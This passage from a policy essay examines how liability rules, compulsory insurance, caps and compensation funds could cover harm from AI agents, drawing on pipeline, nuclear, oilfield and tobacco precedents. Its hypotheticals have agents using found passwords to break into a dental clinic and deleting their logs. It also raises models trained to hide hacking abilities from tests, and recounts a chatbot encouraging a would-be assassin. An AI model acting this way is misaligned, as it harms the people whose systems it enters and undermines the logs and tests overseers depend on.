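A few days before that interview, Marcus (2026) answered Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but sees no reason to choose between liability and detailed safety rules. Aviation has both, and he thinks it needs them. He made the same case in 2023 to Senator Josh Hawley, who asked at a hearing why the government should not just let people sue. Marcus said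 litigation could take a decade or more, and Hawley replied that the threat of lawsuits was a powerful tool.

Hawley had a point, since a company can respond to a threat long before any court rules, but the threat is weaker when the payment is further away. If a company discounts future payments at 10% a year, a C$500 million payment due in ten years is equivalent to about C$193 million today. In the worked example, that is low enough for even a rich company under strict liability to skip the precaution, unless the court adds interest for the delay.

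Shavell's work supports Marcus's conclusion for a different reason. A safety rule can require a precaution from a company that has too little money to fear a lawsuit, provided that the regulator knows which precaution to require. But under a safety rule alone, a company that complies does not pay for the harm that remains, so it may still do too much of the risky activity. Strict liability gives a company a reason to limit that activity and to take precautions that no regulator has thought of, but only if the company can pay for the harm. Canada uses both safety rules and strict liability for pipelines. The federal regulator sets and enforces safety standards, and a company that has met all of them still owes money for a spill.

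People who want both liability and regulation still disagree about which should be primary. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have described tort law as mostly a "gap-filler" until proper regulation of the most advanced AI arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because he thinks liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he would also require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, which somebody would have to measure. Weil has the stronger argument for ordinary break-ins, but for a catastrophe that no company could pay for, his case depends on punitive damages that courts may be unable to calculate.

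Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies licensed by the government certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. In effect, this is a negligence rule with the standard written down in advance. Courts would not have to guess what a careful developer does, and developers could take more care than they would under the threat of an uncertain lawsuit. But a certified developer would have no reason to count the misuse that still occurred when deciding how widely to sell its model.

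Bessent's remark that the labs can slow down whenever they like is about their activity level, which existing law does the least to limit. Negligence law gives a careful lab no reason to slow down, because the lab owes nothing for the harm that remains, however many agents it runs. Other existing laws don't give it a reason either. Stanciuc notes that the main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent acting on its own. Congress would have to pass a new law making a careful lab liable without fault for lawsuits to slow it down.

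## Insurance, proof of funds and the cap

Making a careful AI developer liable doesn't help the dental clinic if the developer has no money. The Canadian pipeline rule therefore requires companies to prove they have funds, which added little cost because most pipeline companies already had insurance. AI companies would find this requirement harder to meet, because insurers are excluding AI from their ordinary business policies and the specialist policies on sale in 2026 pay at most US$50 million.

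### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who suffer a loss. To set a premium, it needs records of past losses. It also needs an upper limit on what it might have to pay, and customers whose losses are mostly independent, so that they don't all claim in the same year. And it needs to avoid moral hazard, where customers become much more careless once they have cover.

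Pipeline spills meet these conditions fairly well. Canadian officials had years of spill records to work from, corrosion in one pipe doesn't burst another, and a line can spill only the oil in it or still flowing into it.

AI agents have a short record that goes out of date quickly. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the tasks that agents can finish on their own double in length about every four months, so last year's claims involve systems that few people still use. They estimate that between 2023 and 2025 AI use grew by about 350% a year and incidents by about 100%, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They consider the data too noisy for firm conclusions, and the estimate doesn't measure the size of losses. The worst losses grew over the same years, from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented to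 lawsuits over deaths, and large enough claims can ruin an insurer even if there are fewer of them.

Insurers have previously priced a new danger with very little data. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a 1981 study that inferred accident rates from the premiums American nuclear insurers charged. The premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. But those insurers employed engineers who inspected the plants, and a reactor stays much the same for decades. An AI insurer would have to inspect a product that changes several times a year, for example by hiring people to try to make it misbehave.

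Inspection is also the main remedy for moral hazard. An insurer can charge careless customers more, leave part of each loss with them or insist on precautions, but only if it can see what they do. Two AI agents that give financial advice may look identical from outside even though only one company has a person review the risky answers. If both companies pay the same premium, the careful one overpays and may drop its cover, leaving the insurer with the careless one. Insurers may not be inspecting closely yet. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five reported mature controls over autonomous agents.

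Trout and colleagues think private insurers could at most absorb an AI catastrophe costing tens of billions of dollars. They expect almost no private cover above roughly US$50 billion.

### One flaw, thousands of claims

AI differs most from pipelines in how losses cluster. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a flaw in one model can affect thousands of customers on the same day.

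Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that run AI agents, and each break-in costs C$80,000. In the first column below, each business has its own 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a break-in each year. In the second, all 10,000 use the same model, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a flaw makes every agent break in somewhere at the same time. The insurer keeps enough capital to pay for a bad year, and its investors expect to earn 5% a year on that capital.

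| | Separate break-ins | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | C$800,000 | C$800,000 |
| Loss in a bad year | C$1.6 million (20 claims) | C$800 million (10,000 claims) |
| Premium per business | About C$84 | About C$4,080 |

The average loss is the same, but the premium is nearly fifty times higher because the insurer has to keep C$800 million available for a claim that will probably never come. A real insurer could charge less by sharing the risk with other insurers around the world, but it would still charge far more than C$84.

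The danger is smaller because developers sell several kinds of model with different weaknesses and fix known flaws quickly, and because many application makers keep a second developer's model ready. A second model helps most when the first stops working, but it helps less with break-ins, where the damage may be complete before anyone thinks of switching.

Insurers mostly protect themselves with low limits and exclusions for failures of the underlying model. The six-person firm whose scheduling agent used a dentist's password might be covered if the cause was the firm's decision to give the agent a whole mailbox, but not if the cause was the model's tendency to use any password it finds. Both contributed, and without good logs nobody could say how much each did. This is another reason to make the developer liable for hosted models. If the law relied on deployers and their insurers, losses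 from a flaw in the model, which its deployers share, would be the most likely to go unpaid.

Changes in the law can also make losses cluster, because a single appeal court ruling can increase what every AI company owes. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. A statute with a clear trigger and a fixed limit would make such surprises less likely, although passing it would itself be a similar shock.

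### What the limit does for insurers and victims

Insurers don't need a legal limit on liability, because every policy already states the most it will pay. An insurer can sell C$100 million of cover to a company with unlimited liability and never owe more than that. The legal limit mainly helps the company, which can then insure the full amount it might owe when it is not at fault. It also makes proof of funds possible, since no company can prove that it could pay an unlimited amount.

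Victims bear any loss above the limit. Suppose a flaw makes one developer's agents corrupt the databases of 20,000 clinics, costing each clinic C$80,000, or C$1.6 billion in total. If the limit is C$1 billion and the developer has the funds to pay it, each clinic receives C$50,000 and bears the other C$30,000. Now suppose the law has no limit and requires no proof of funds, and the developer's only asset is a C$70 million insurance policy, roughly the largest specialist policy on the market. Each clinic then receives only C$3,500. The clinics are much better off with limited liability backed by proof of funds than with unlimited liability that the developer can't pay.

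The example treats 20,000 break-ins as one event. If each were a separate event with its own C$1 billion limit, the limit would never apply and the developer would owe the full C$1.6 billion. Insurers faced a similar question after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Courts often consider how close together losses were in time and place, which makes little sense for software. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies name the common cause instead, such as errors that all come from one bad dataset. An AI statute should use the same definition as the policies it requires, because otherwise a company could owe for 20,000 events while its insurance pays for one.

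*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects similar disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A trigger based on entering a computer system without permission would give insurers a fairly definite term to write into contracts.

A statute should also say what happens when the developer was grossly negligent. Insurers sometimes refuse to pay in such cases, which discourages carelessness but would leave the developer's victims without cover. A compulsory policy could require the insurer to pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer.

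### What AI companies can buy in 2026

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that do not mention AI, such as general liability and cyber policies. This cover, which insurers call "silent", can be valuable because courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour. But insurers never charged for it and are now removing it. American consumers filed about 800 lawsuits over AI in 2025, 140% more than the year before. Since January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, has offered insurers a clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and other insurers have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such exclusions.

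A few specialist insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI failures such as false statements and leaked data, but these policies are expensive and often narrow. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in that market, though the coauthors include people from large insurers, universities and AI companies.

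The largest losses are the least likely to be insured. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Kahn cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic expect a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. If Trout and the executives are right, the industry's ordinary insurance would not cover the disaster it considers most likely.

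The richest companies don't need an outside insurer. Many large corporations own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, and Trout expects companies such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft to use captives to satisfy any insurance law that allows them. A captive adds no outside money unless it buys cover from other insurers. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, has net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a clinic with a claim against it doesn't need the money to come from an outside insurer.

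### Carrying over the pipeline regulator's tools

Pipeline companies report their financial resources on the Canada Energy Regulator's *Financial Resources Plan* (2026), a form that an AI regulator could use almost unchanged. The form separates what a company could obtain within five business days, such as cash and unused bank credit, from slower resources, such as insurance and a parent company's guarantee. If the parent holds the insurance, the policy must name the pipeline company as an insured. For AI, that rule would stop a large corporate group from citing a policy that does not cover the subsidiary running its riskiest agents.

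The readily accessible share of 5% would be C$50 million for a developer with a C$1 billion limit. Officials based the 5% on past spills, and nobody has equivalent records for AI. In the example with 20,000 clinics, C$50 million comes to C$2,500 each, which might pay a technician to restore a backup but not much more. That could still be the most useful money a small clinic receives, because the rest may take years to arrive.

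A pooled fund would also work for AI, depending on who joins. The C$250 million minimum for pipelines is based on the assumption that members will seldom need the money at the same time. Hospitals that all use one model could exhaust a pool of that size in a day. Developers that train different models would be better suited to share a fund, since a flaw in one company's model is less likely to appear in another's.

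The harder choice is which kinds of money to accept. According to the Canada Gazette, officials drawing up the pipeline list considered how well each kind of resource was protected from a company's creditors. That protection matters when a company goes bankrupt while facing claims for harm. Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot platform Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that the company faced several lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. According to the company's statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it will close the platform if no suitable buyer comes forward.

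Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". High costs alone might have caused the bankruptcy, so the case is weak evidence that liability destroys AI companies, but it is better evidence that they can fail while claims against them are unresolved. The company listed more than 200 parties as creditors or others to notify, and people with unpaid injury claims generally have to share what is left with other unsecured creditors.

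If such a company had used its own cash as proof of funds, the cash might have been gone by the time it filed, or other creditors might have had an equal claim to it. An insurance policy or a bank's letter of credit would have been much safer for victims. The Canadian regulator orders companies to hold a particular kind of resource only when it sees a reason, such as doubts about a company's finances. An AI regulator should probably issue that order from the start for young AI companies that lose money every year.

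### What could an AI limit be based on?

The lower pipeline limits came from records of past spills. The nearest equivalent for AI is the record of software failures that spread quickly, and losses from those vary enormously. Trout puts insured losses from two computer attacks in 2017 at US$60 million for WannaCry and US$3 billion for NotPetya. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost insurers between US$400 million and US$1.5 billion. Insured losses are only part of the harm. Trout and colleagues put total American losses from the CrowdStrike failure in the tens of billions of dollars, so a C$1 billion limit would have covered a small fraction of them.

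Insurers also estimate losses from hypothetical disasters. For a catastrophic cyberattack in the United States, the estimates that Trout collected range from US$23.8 billion to US$1.1 trillion. Much of the gap arises because the lower figure includes only insured losses, while the higher one includes five years of lost economic output. A legislature would have to decide which of these losses a developer should pay for before it could use the estimates to set a cap on liability.

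American nuclear law instead sets the limit at the most insurance the industry can get, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). This guarantees that companies can comply, but the limit depends on what insurers are willing to sell rather than on what victims might lose. Applied to AI in 2026, the same rule might produce a limit of about US$50 million.

The pipeline classes suggest a better method because they rely on physical features such as capacity and pressure. For AI, the equivalent of capacity might be how much customers use a company's agents, which Trout and colleagues also recommend as a basis for premiums. The equivalent of pressure might be how well the company's models can hack. A company with several gas pipelines takes the class of its riskiest one, and a developer could likewise take the class of its most capable model.

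However, if a developer's limit depended on a hacking test, the developer would save money when its model did badly. It could train the model to hide its abilities or choose a test that doesn't reveal them, whereas a pipeline owner can't disguise a pipe's diameter. The regulator would therefore need to run the tests itself or pay someone else to do so. The first limits would still be a matter of judgement, as the C$1 billion for oil was. They would also need more frequent review than pipeline limits, because a model's abilities change much faster than a pipeline's size.

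### Compulsory cover in the Texas oilfields

The best evidence on compulsory insurance comes from oil and gas production. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied what happened when Texas required producers to insure against environmental costs they might otherwise have escaped through bankruptcy. Small producers then caused substantially less environmental damage and produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Trout cites the study as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes when companies have too few assets to cover the harm they cause.

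Unlike the research on American chemical plants, the Texas study found a change in activity level as well as in care, as the theory of strict liability predicts. The finding applies most directly to AI companies like the six-person scheduling firm, because Texas had many small producers that could go bankrupt and leave others to clean up. It applies less to a handful of very rich developers.

The requirement imposes a cost on small firms that were never going to cause harm. According to Trout, technology companies typically pay 0.3% to 3% of the maximum payout for cover against professional mistakes. At those rates, C$1 million of cover would cost the scheduling firm C$3,000 to C$30,000 a year, and the firm has only C$10,000. If its insurer can't tell that it is careful, it pays the higher price or closes. Texas regulators had an easier task because oil wells and the damage they do are familiar,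 so providers of cover had a reasonable idea of what to charge.

### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

Another weakness of compulsory insurance is that insurers can withdraw cover after a disaster. Before September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. Afterwards they excluded it or raised prices so sharply that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid over 275 times as much per dollar of cover. If the law had required airports to have terrorism insurance to operate, many would have had to close. An AI law with strict proof of funds could likewise force careful developers to close after one competitor causes a catastrophe.

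Electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear reactors without affordable insurance, so the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act channels the cost of an accident to the plant's operator and requires operators to carry insurance. Insurers pay roughly the first US$500 million, the nuclear industry as a whole pays about the next US$13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest.

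Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident has used up the first. This avoids leaving billions of dollars idle, and it gives every owner a reason to worry about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners set up an institute that inspects plants and shares data about incidents. Their jointly owned insurer gives discounts to plants that do well. Serious incidents have fallen sharply since then, but government regulators were inspecting the same plants throughout, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the insurers.

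Canada's pipeline rule has a weak version of the nuclear scheme's second layer: the regulator can charge other companies for a spill when the responsible one can't pay. But the regulator can recover only what the government chose to spend, whereas the nuclear layer is money that the owners have already promised to victims. The nuclear cap is also more generous to operators than the pipeline cap, because it applies even if the operator was careless.

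A second layer of coverage, shared among companies as it is among US nuclear reactors, would be harder to fund for AI. The United States has about 95 reactors, so US$13 billion comes to about US$137 million each. The same amount split among five frontier developers would be US$2.6 billion each. They might also have to pay when money was hard to raise, since a disaster caused by one AI company could reduce the value of all of them and make investors unwilling to lend. A smaller shared layer would be more realistic, with the government covering more of the rest in return for safety requirements and a fee.

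### Trout's case for a nuclear model

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argued for applying much of the nuclear model to AI. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents that harm people other than their customers, and nobody else would be liable for those accidents. His 2025 article explains why he would also require developers to buy insurance.

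Bankruptcy is only a small part of his argument, because the largest developers could pay US$20 billion, which is about the most that any company can insure. He is more concerned that developers are racing for customers, that safety research often benefits competitors who did not pay for it, and that founders tend to be overconfident. An insurer charges a premium every year for the risk of a catastrophe. A founder who is sure the catastrophe will never happen still has to pay the premium, and can reduce it only by persuading someone outside the company that the risk is lower.

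Trout doesn't think every insurance requirement would achieve this. If the law made many companies buy perhaps US$100 million of general cover, he expects insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and learn about the risk only as claims came in. He would require cover from only a few frontier developers, for catastrophes named in the law, with payouts of at least US$2 billion. Captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, would not count. He hopes the developers would respond by setting up a jointly owned insurer. If they didn't, he would have the government compel insurers to form a pool. Either way, one specialist institution would insure the whole frontier industry. It could afford to fund safety research because its customers could not take the results to a cheaper rival.

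Trout's ban on captive insurers conflicts with the pipeline rule, which lets companies use their own money. Which is right depends on whether proof of funds is meant to pay the clinic or to have somebody outside the company inspect its models. Alphabet's own C$1 billion would pay the clinic as well as an insurer's would, and costs less to arrange, but it wouldn't lead to an outside inspection. The pipeline approach seems good enough for ordinary break-ins, which a rich developer can pay for many times over. Trout's argument is stronger for catastrophes, where a developer has the most reason to deceive itself.

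The price of insurance is a serious obstacle. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year, and he expects the market to fail well before cover reaches US$1 billion. Copying the rule for the top pipeline class, with insurance for the full C$1 billion, would therefore probably fail unless the government organised the cover. Even a smaller insurance requirement could make a company give up its agent. The company in the earlier worked example earned C$4 million a year from its agent after paying for precautions and faced a C$200 million limit. Insuring that limit at 6% would cost C$12 million a year, although the company's expected payments were only C$2 million. It would abandon the agent, even if the agent were much safer, because the insurer is charging mostly for its own uncertainty.

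### Would insurers make AI safer?

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, since it covers the same kind of break-in that the clinic suffered. It has done well as a business. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of the premiums they collected. But an insurer can make money by excluding large losses as well as by preventing them. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach.

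Cyber insurance has a mixed record on safety. Insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), which is a real improvement, but they were slow to do so. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers competing for customers were reluctant to impose conditions, and that earlier requirements might have lessened the wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. In his own article, Trout blames the pandemic for the losses of those years. Both explanations could be true, since the move to home working would have been harder for criminals to exploit if more companies had already used multi-factor authentication.

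Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two legal scholars whose work Trout discusses, doubt that insurers can tell which AI companies are riskier than others, given how badly insurers have done this for cybersecurity. Trout accepts that it will be difficult but replies that crude measures still help. Even if the premium depends only on the number of users and their industry, a developer pays more as it spreads its agents more widely. This gives it a reason to limit its activity level, which negligence law does not. But such a premium gives the developer no reason to make each agent safer unless the insurer also requires particular precautions.

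American malpractice insurers shared their confidential anaesthesia claims with the anaesthetists' professional society, which used them to develop safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted those practices. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and drugs presumably explain some of that, but doctors also learned from the shared claims what was killing their patients. Cyber insurers, by contrast, mostly kept their claims data to themselves until several large ones set up a joint company in 2021. AI insurers will also be tempted to keep their data to themselves, because a company that knows more about losses than its rivals can choose the best customers.

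The liability rule affects how insurers use what they know about risk. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by helping its customers avoid blame for them. Trout and colleagues mention evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information. A single insurer for the whole industry might even prefer low safety standards, since courts often judge carelessness by what other companies do. Under strict liability, the insurer pays whether or not its customer was at fault, so it saves money mainly by reducing harm. The Canadian rule would give AI insurers that incentive for losses below the limit. For larger losses, an insurer whose policy pays more than the limit would still have a reason to hide its customer's mistakes.

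## Harm spread over many people or many causes

Once the dental clinic has traced the break-in to a developer's agent, the only thing it can't prove is carelessness, so it can win under a rule that doesn't require proof of fault. Ball doubts that tort law should govern how companies develop frontier AI, but thinks it is reasonably well suited to the varied harms, such as the clinic's loss, that people and businesses will cause by using AI.

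Some losses would go uncompensated even if victims didn't have to prove fault, because they are too small to sue over or have so many possible causes that no victim can show which one was responsible. A developer that expects no successful claims for such harm has no more reason to prevent it under strict liability than under negligence.

### Four kinds of diffuse harm

- Small losses to many people. In June 2025 an Ohio utility told households to expect a US$27 increase in their electricity bills, partly because of demand from data centres, according to Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*.
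- Raised risk that nobody can trace to individual cases. Owen, in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, cites studies in which chatbots responded badly to people in a mental health crisis. Owen, a McGill University professor who was advising the Canadian government, gives no figures for how often this happens or how many people it injures.
- Harm from many systems together. Faivre and Cen describe writers and artists who lose work to AI systems trained on material like theirs. An illustrator whose commissions dry up usually cannot say which image generator her clients now use.
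- Damage to shared goods. A poll by Owen's research centre found that one in four Canadians came across fake news sites during the 2025 federal election, in which AI-generated advertisements posed as news. The poll did not measure how many people believed them, or how many of the sites used AI.

The Ohio bills fit two of these descriptions, because no single data centre caused the whole increase. None of the four examples involves an agent that entered a computer without permission, so the trigger closest to the pipeline rule would not cover any of them. A legislature could choose a wider trigger, but the victims would then face the obstacles below.

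### Fifteen dollars each

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays people's bills. A faulty update makes it pay two million phone bills one day late, and each customer owes a C$15 late fee. The harm totals C$30 million, but hardly anyone will spend a day in small claims court to recover C$15. Even if a C$2 million test would have caught the fault, the threat of individual lawsuits gave the company no reason to pay for it, whether or not the law requires customers to prove carelessness.

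A class action lets one customer sue on behalf of all two million. If the lawyers take 25%, C$22.5 million remains, or C$11.25 per customer. The company could credit this to every account automatically. If customers have to fill in a form and only 5% do, those customers receive about C$1.1 million in total, and somebody has to decide where the rest goes. Whoever receives it, the payment still deters other companies as long as the money isn't returned to the company that was sued.

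Strict liability helps a class action less than one might expect, because it removes only the question of fault, which a court can decide once for the whole class. Whether the company tested its update properly, for example, has the same answer for every customer. The court must still decide harder questions, such as who would have paid late anyway, whose answers differ between customers.

Here a court could answer most of those questions from the company's records. It could not do so for a wrong AI search summary, because nobody records who believed the summary and what they did next. When the records identify the victims, a regulator with the power to order refunds could use them just as well as a court, without the lawyers taking their 25%.

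### Losses of money alone

Canadian negligence law also generally does not compensate losses like the late fees, whatever their size, because they are pure economic loss, which *Supreme Court of Canada Revisits Pure Economic Loss* defines as economic loss unconnected to personal injury or property damage.

In 2008 Maple Leaf Foods recalled meat that might have contained listeria, a dangerous bacterium. Owners of Mr. Sub sandwich franchises proposed a class action for lost business. Cassels' *Mr. Sub Franchisees’ Claims Don’t Cut the Mustard* (2020) explains that their claims were for business losses alone because there was no evidence that the meat had harmed any of their customers. The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *The Duty of Care for Pure Economic Loss* (2020), the decision confirmed that Canadian tort law gives no general protection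 against pure economic loss, even when someone causes it on purpose.

Courts make exceptions for careless statements and services, for shoddy goods and buildings, and for some losses that follow from damage to another person's property. The customers with late fees might rely on the exception for services, or sue under their contract with the company. They have no contract with the developer of the underlying model, so suing the developer would be harder.

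Dropping the fault requirement would not automatically remove the bar on claims for purely economic loss, so an AI statute would have to say which economic losses it covers. The phrase "actual loss or damage" in Canada's pipeline statute seems wide enough to include a hotel that loses bookings because oil reached its beach, though no court is known to have said so.

The bar exists partly because economic losses can spread without any obvious end. Suppose an agent breaks into a payment network and shuts it down for a day, and 500,000 shops lose C$4,000 each, or C$2 billion in total. If the developer's limit is C$1 billion and all private claimants share it in proportion to their losses, a clinic whose database the same agent corrupted will recover less than half of its C$80,000. A legislature that wanted to include the shops could put claims for injuries and damaged property or data first,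 and give the shops whatever remained.

### A 10% rise in injuries

Now suppose that 20 million people use a chatbot. Without it, 1,000 of them would suffer a certain injury each year. With it, 1,100 do. Let RR be the rate of injury with the system divided by the rate without it, so that here RR is 1.1. If nothing else distinguishes the victims, the probability that the chatbot caused any one person's injury is

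(RR − 1) / RR = 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%.

The "more probably than not" test requires a probability above 50%, so all 1,100 people fail it, even though the chatbot injured 100 of them. If each injury costs C$200,000, the chatbot causes C$20 million of harm a year and its developer pays nothing, however strict its liability is.

| RR | Injuries a year | Caused by the system | Probability of causation | Claims that succeed |
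|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1,500 | 500 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 67% | 3,000 |

Once RR is above 2, the test errs in the other direction. In the last row, the developer pays for 1,000 injuries that would have happened anyway. Some American courts hold that statistics alone can prove causation once the risk has doubled, while British judges have disagreed about how far to rely on that threshold.

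The formula assumes that the system only adds injuries. If the system also hastens injuries that would have happened later, it has contributed to more cases than the formula counts. The formula also ignores what a court can learn about a particular victim, which may be a lot when the system is a chatbot. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth with a crossbow. When he told his chatbot companion that he was an assassin, it replied, "I'm impressed." The sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime.

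A transcript like Chail's could raise a claim far above 9%. It helps less when the complaint is that a chatbot failed to do something, such as direct a distressed user to a crisis line, because it shows that the chatbot didn't do so but not whether the user would have called if it had.

A legislature could instead make the developer pay every victim 9% of their loss, or about C$18,000 each. The payments would total C$20 million, which is the loss the chatbot caused, so the developer would have the right incentive. But 1,000 people would receive money for injuries the chatbot did not cause, and the 100 it did injure would each receive about C$182,000 less than they lost.

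### When the victim cannot tell which company did it

Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Sindell later developed a tumour and alleged that the drug had caused it. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and the trial court dismissed her case because, after so many years, she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills.

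In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California revived Sindell's lawsuit against makers of the drug DES. The court held that if a victim sues the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each must pay a part of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills that caused her injury. One company had already avoided liability by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

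Over many cases, the rule should make each company pay for roughly the harm it caused, though it looks unfair in a single case because a company with 10% of the market probably did not make the pills that hurt that victim. If DES injured 1,000 women equally, that company would pay 10% of each of 1,000 judgments. It would pay the same total if every victim could identify the maker of her pills and 100 of them won full damages from it. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that the ruling abandoned the basic requirement of a causal link between the defendant and the injury. He also pointed out that companies within reach of California's courts might have to pay the shares of companies that were not.

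A market-share rule assumes that every company's pills are equally dangerous, but AI models differ in how dangerous they are. A developer with 40% of chatbot users might cause only 5% of the injuries because its model responds well to users in crisis. The rule would make that developer pay for injuries caused by its competitors' worse models, so it would have less reason to keep its own model safe.

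Copies of a single open-weight model are a better fit. Suppose investigators know which open model the agent that broke into the clinic used, but thousands of firms run copies of that model and the agent has deleted its logs. The copies have the same weights, much as the DES pills had the same formula. But each firm may have added its own instructions and safeguards, and there are no sales figures for free downloads. The clinic would also have to sue enough firms to account for a substantial share of the model's use, which would cost far more than C$80,000.

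Market-share liability does not help the 1,100 chatbot users, who may know which chatbot they used but cannot show that any chatbot caused their injuries. The California court's main reason for its rule is also weaker without fault. The court thought that negligent companies should bear the loss rather than an innocent victim, but under a no-fault rule the companies may be innocent too.

### The tobacco claims

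British Columbia dealt with a similar problem of proof by letting the government sue on behalf of the whole population. Under the *Tobacco Damages and Health Care Costs Recovery Act* (2000), the province can recover what it spends on treating tobacco-related disease without identifying patients or proving what made any one of them ill. It can use population studies to prove causation, and each manufacturer pays in proportion to its market share. Florida had earlier used most of these methods, according to the CBA's *Evaluating the Efficacy of Health Care Cost Recovery Litigation in Canada*.

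The province must still prove that the manufacturer breached a duty it owed to people in British Columbia. The Government of British Columbia's *Tobacco Litigation* lists the alleged wrongs, which include selling "light" cigarettes as safer when the companies knew they were not, aiming advertisements at children and conspiring to suppress research. Once the province proves a breach and shows that smoking can cause disease, the court must presume that the breach led people to smoke and that smoking made some of them ill. A manufacturer can reduce the amount it owes by proving otherwise.

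Under the pipeline rule, a claimant does not have to prove fault but must still meet the ordinary test of causation. The tobacco law requires the province to prove fault, but not causation in each individual case. Torys' *British Columbia enacts Bill 24 to recoup vaping-related health care costs* (2025) calls the province's similar new law on vaping "a form of strict liability", a label that can obscure this difference because the province has to prove a breach under that law too.

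Three tobacco manufacturers eventually settled with their creditors across Canada for C$32.5 billion. CTV News reported that British Columbia's share was about C$3.7 billion, payable over at least 18 years. The province had passed its first version of the law in 1998, but the manufacturers persuaded a court that it was unconstitutional. An AI developer that faced such a claim today could reasonably expect many years to pass before it had to pay anything.

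A similar law could cover the chatbot that causes 100 extra injuries. If each injury costs the province C$50,000 to treat, the province could claim C$5 million for the whole group. In 2024 British Columbia introduced a bill that would have let it recover the cost of "health-related wrongs", a term defined so broadly that it might have covered a chatbot worsening its users' mental health. The bill expired when the province called an election that October.

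The claim would cover the province's medical costs but not the victims' lost wages or pain. The tobacco law lets individuals use population studies as evidence too, but they would lose if the study put the probability of causation at 9%.

It would also be harder to gather evidence than it was for cigarettes. People in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so injuries could be 10% more common among its users even if the chatbot harmed nobody. The best evidence would come from the developer, which could release an update to some users before others and compare the two groups. A statute could give the province access to such comparisons.

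A legislature could combine the two laws, so that a developer paid for any statistical increase in injuries, even without proof that it had done anything wrong. The legislature would then have to decide how to account for benefits, a problem that cigarettes did not raise. A chatbot that causes 100 injuries of one kind may prevent 300 of another by persuading people to see a doctor.

### Paying from a fund

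A compensation fund can pay injured people without establishing who hurt whom. Suppose developers pay a levy of C$1 a year for each of the 20 million users. The fund collects C$20 million, which equals the harm the chatbot caused. If the 1,100 injured people had to show only that they used the chatbot and suffered that kind of injury, the fund could give each of them about C$18,000. Paying them all in full would cost C$220 million, or C$11 a user.

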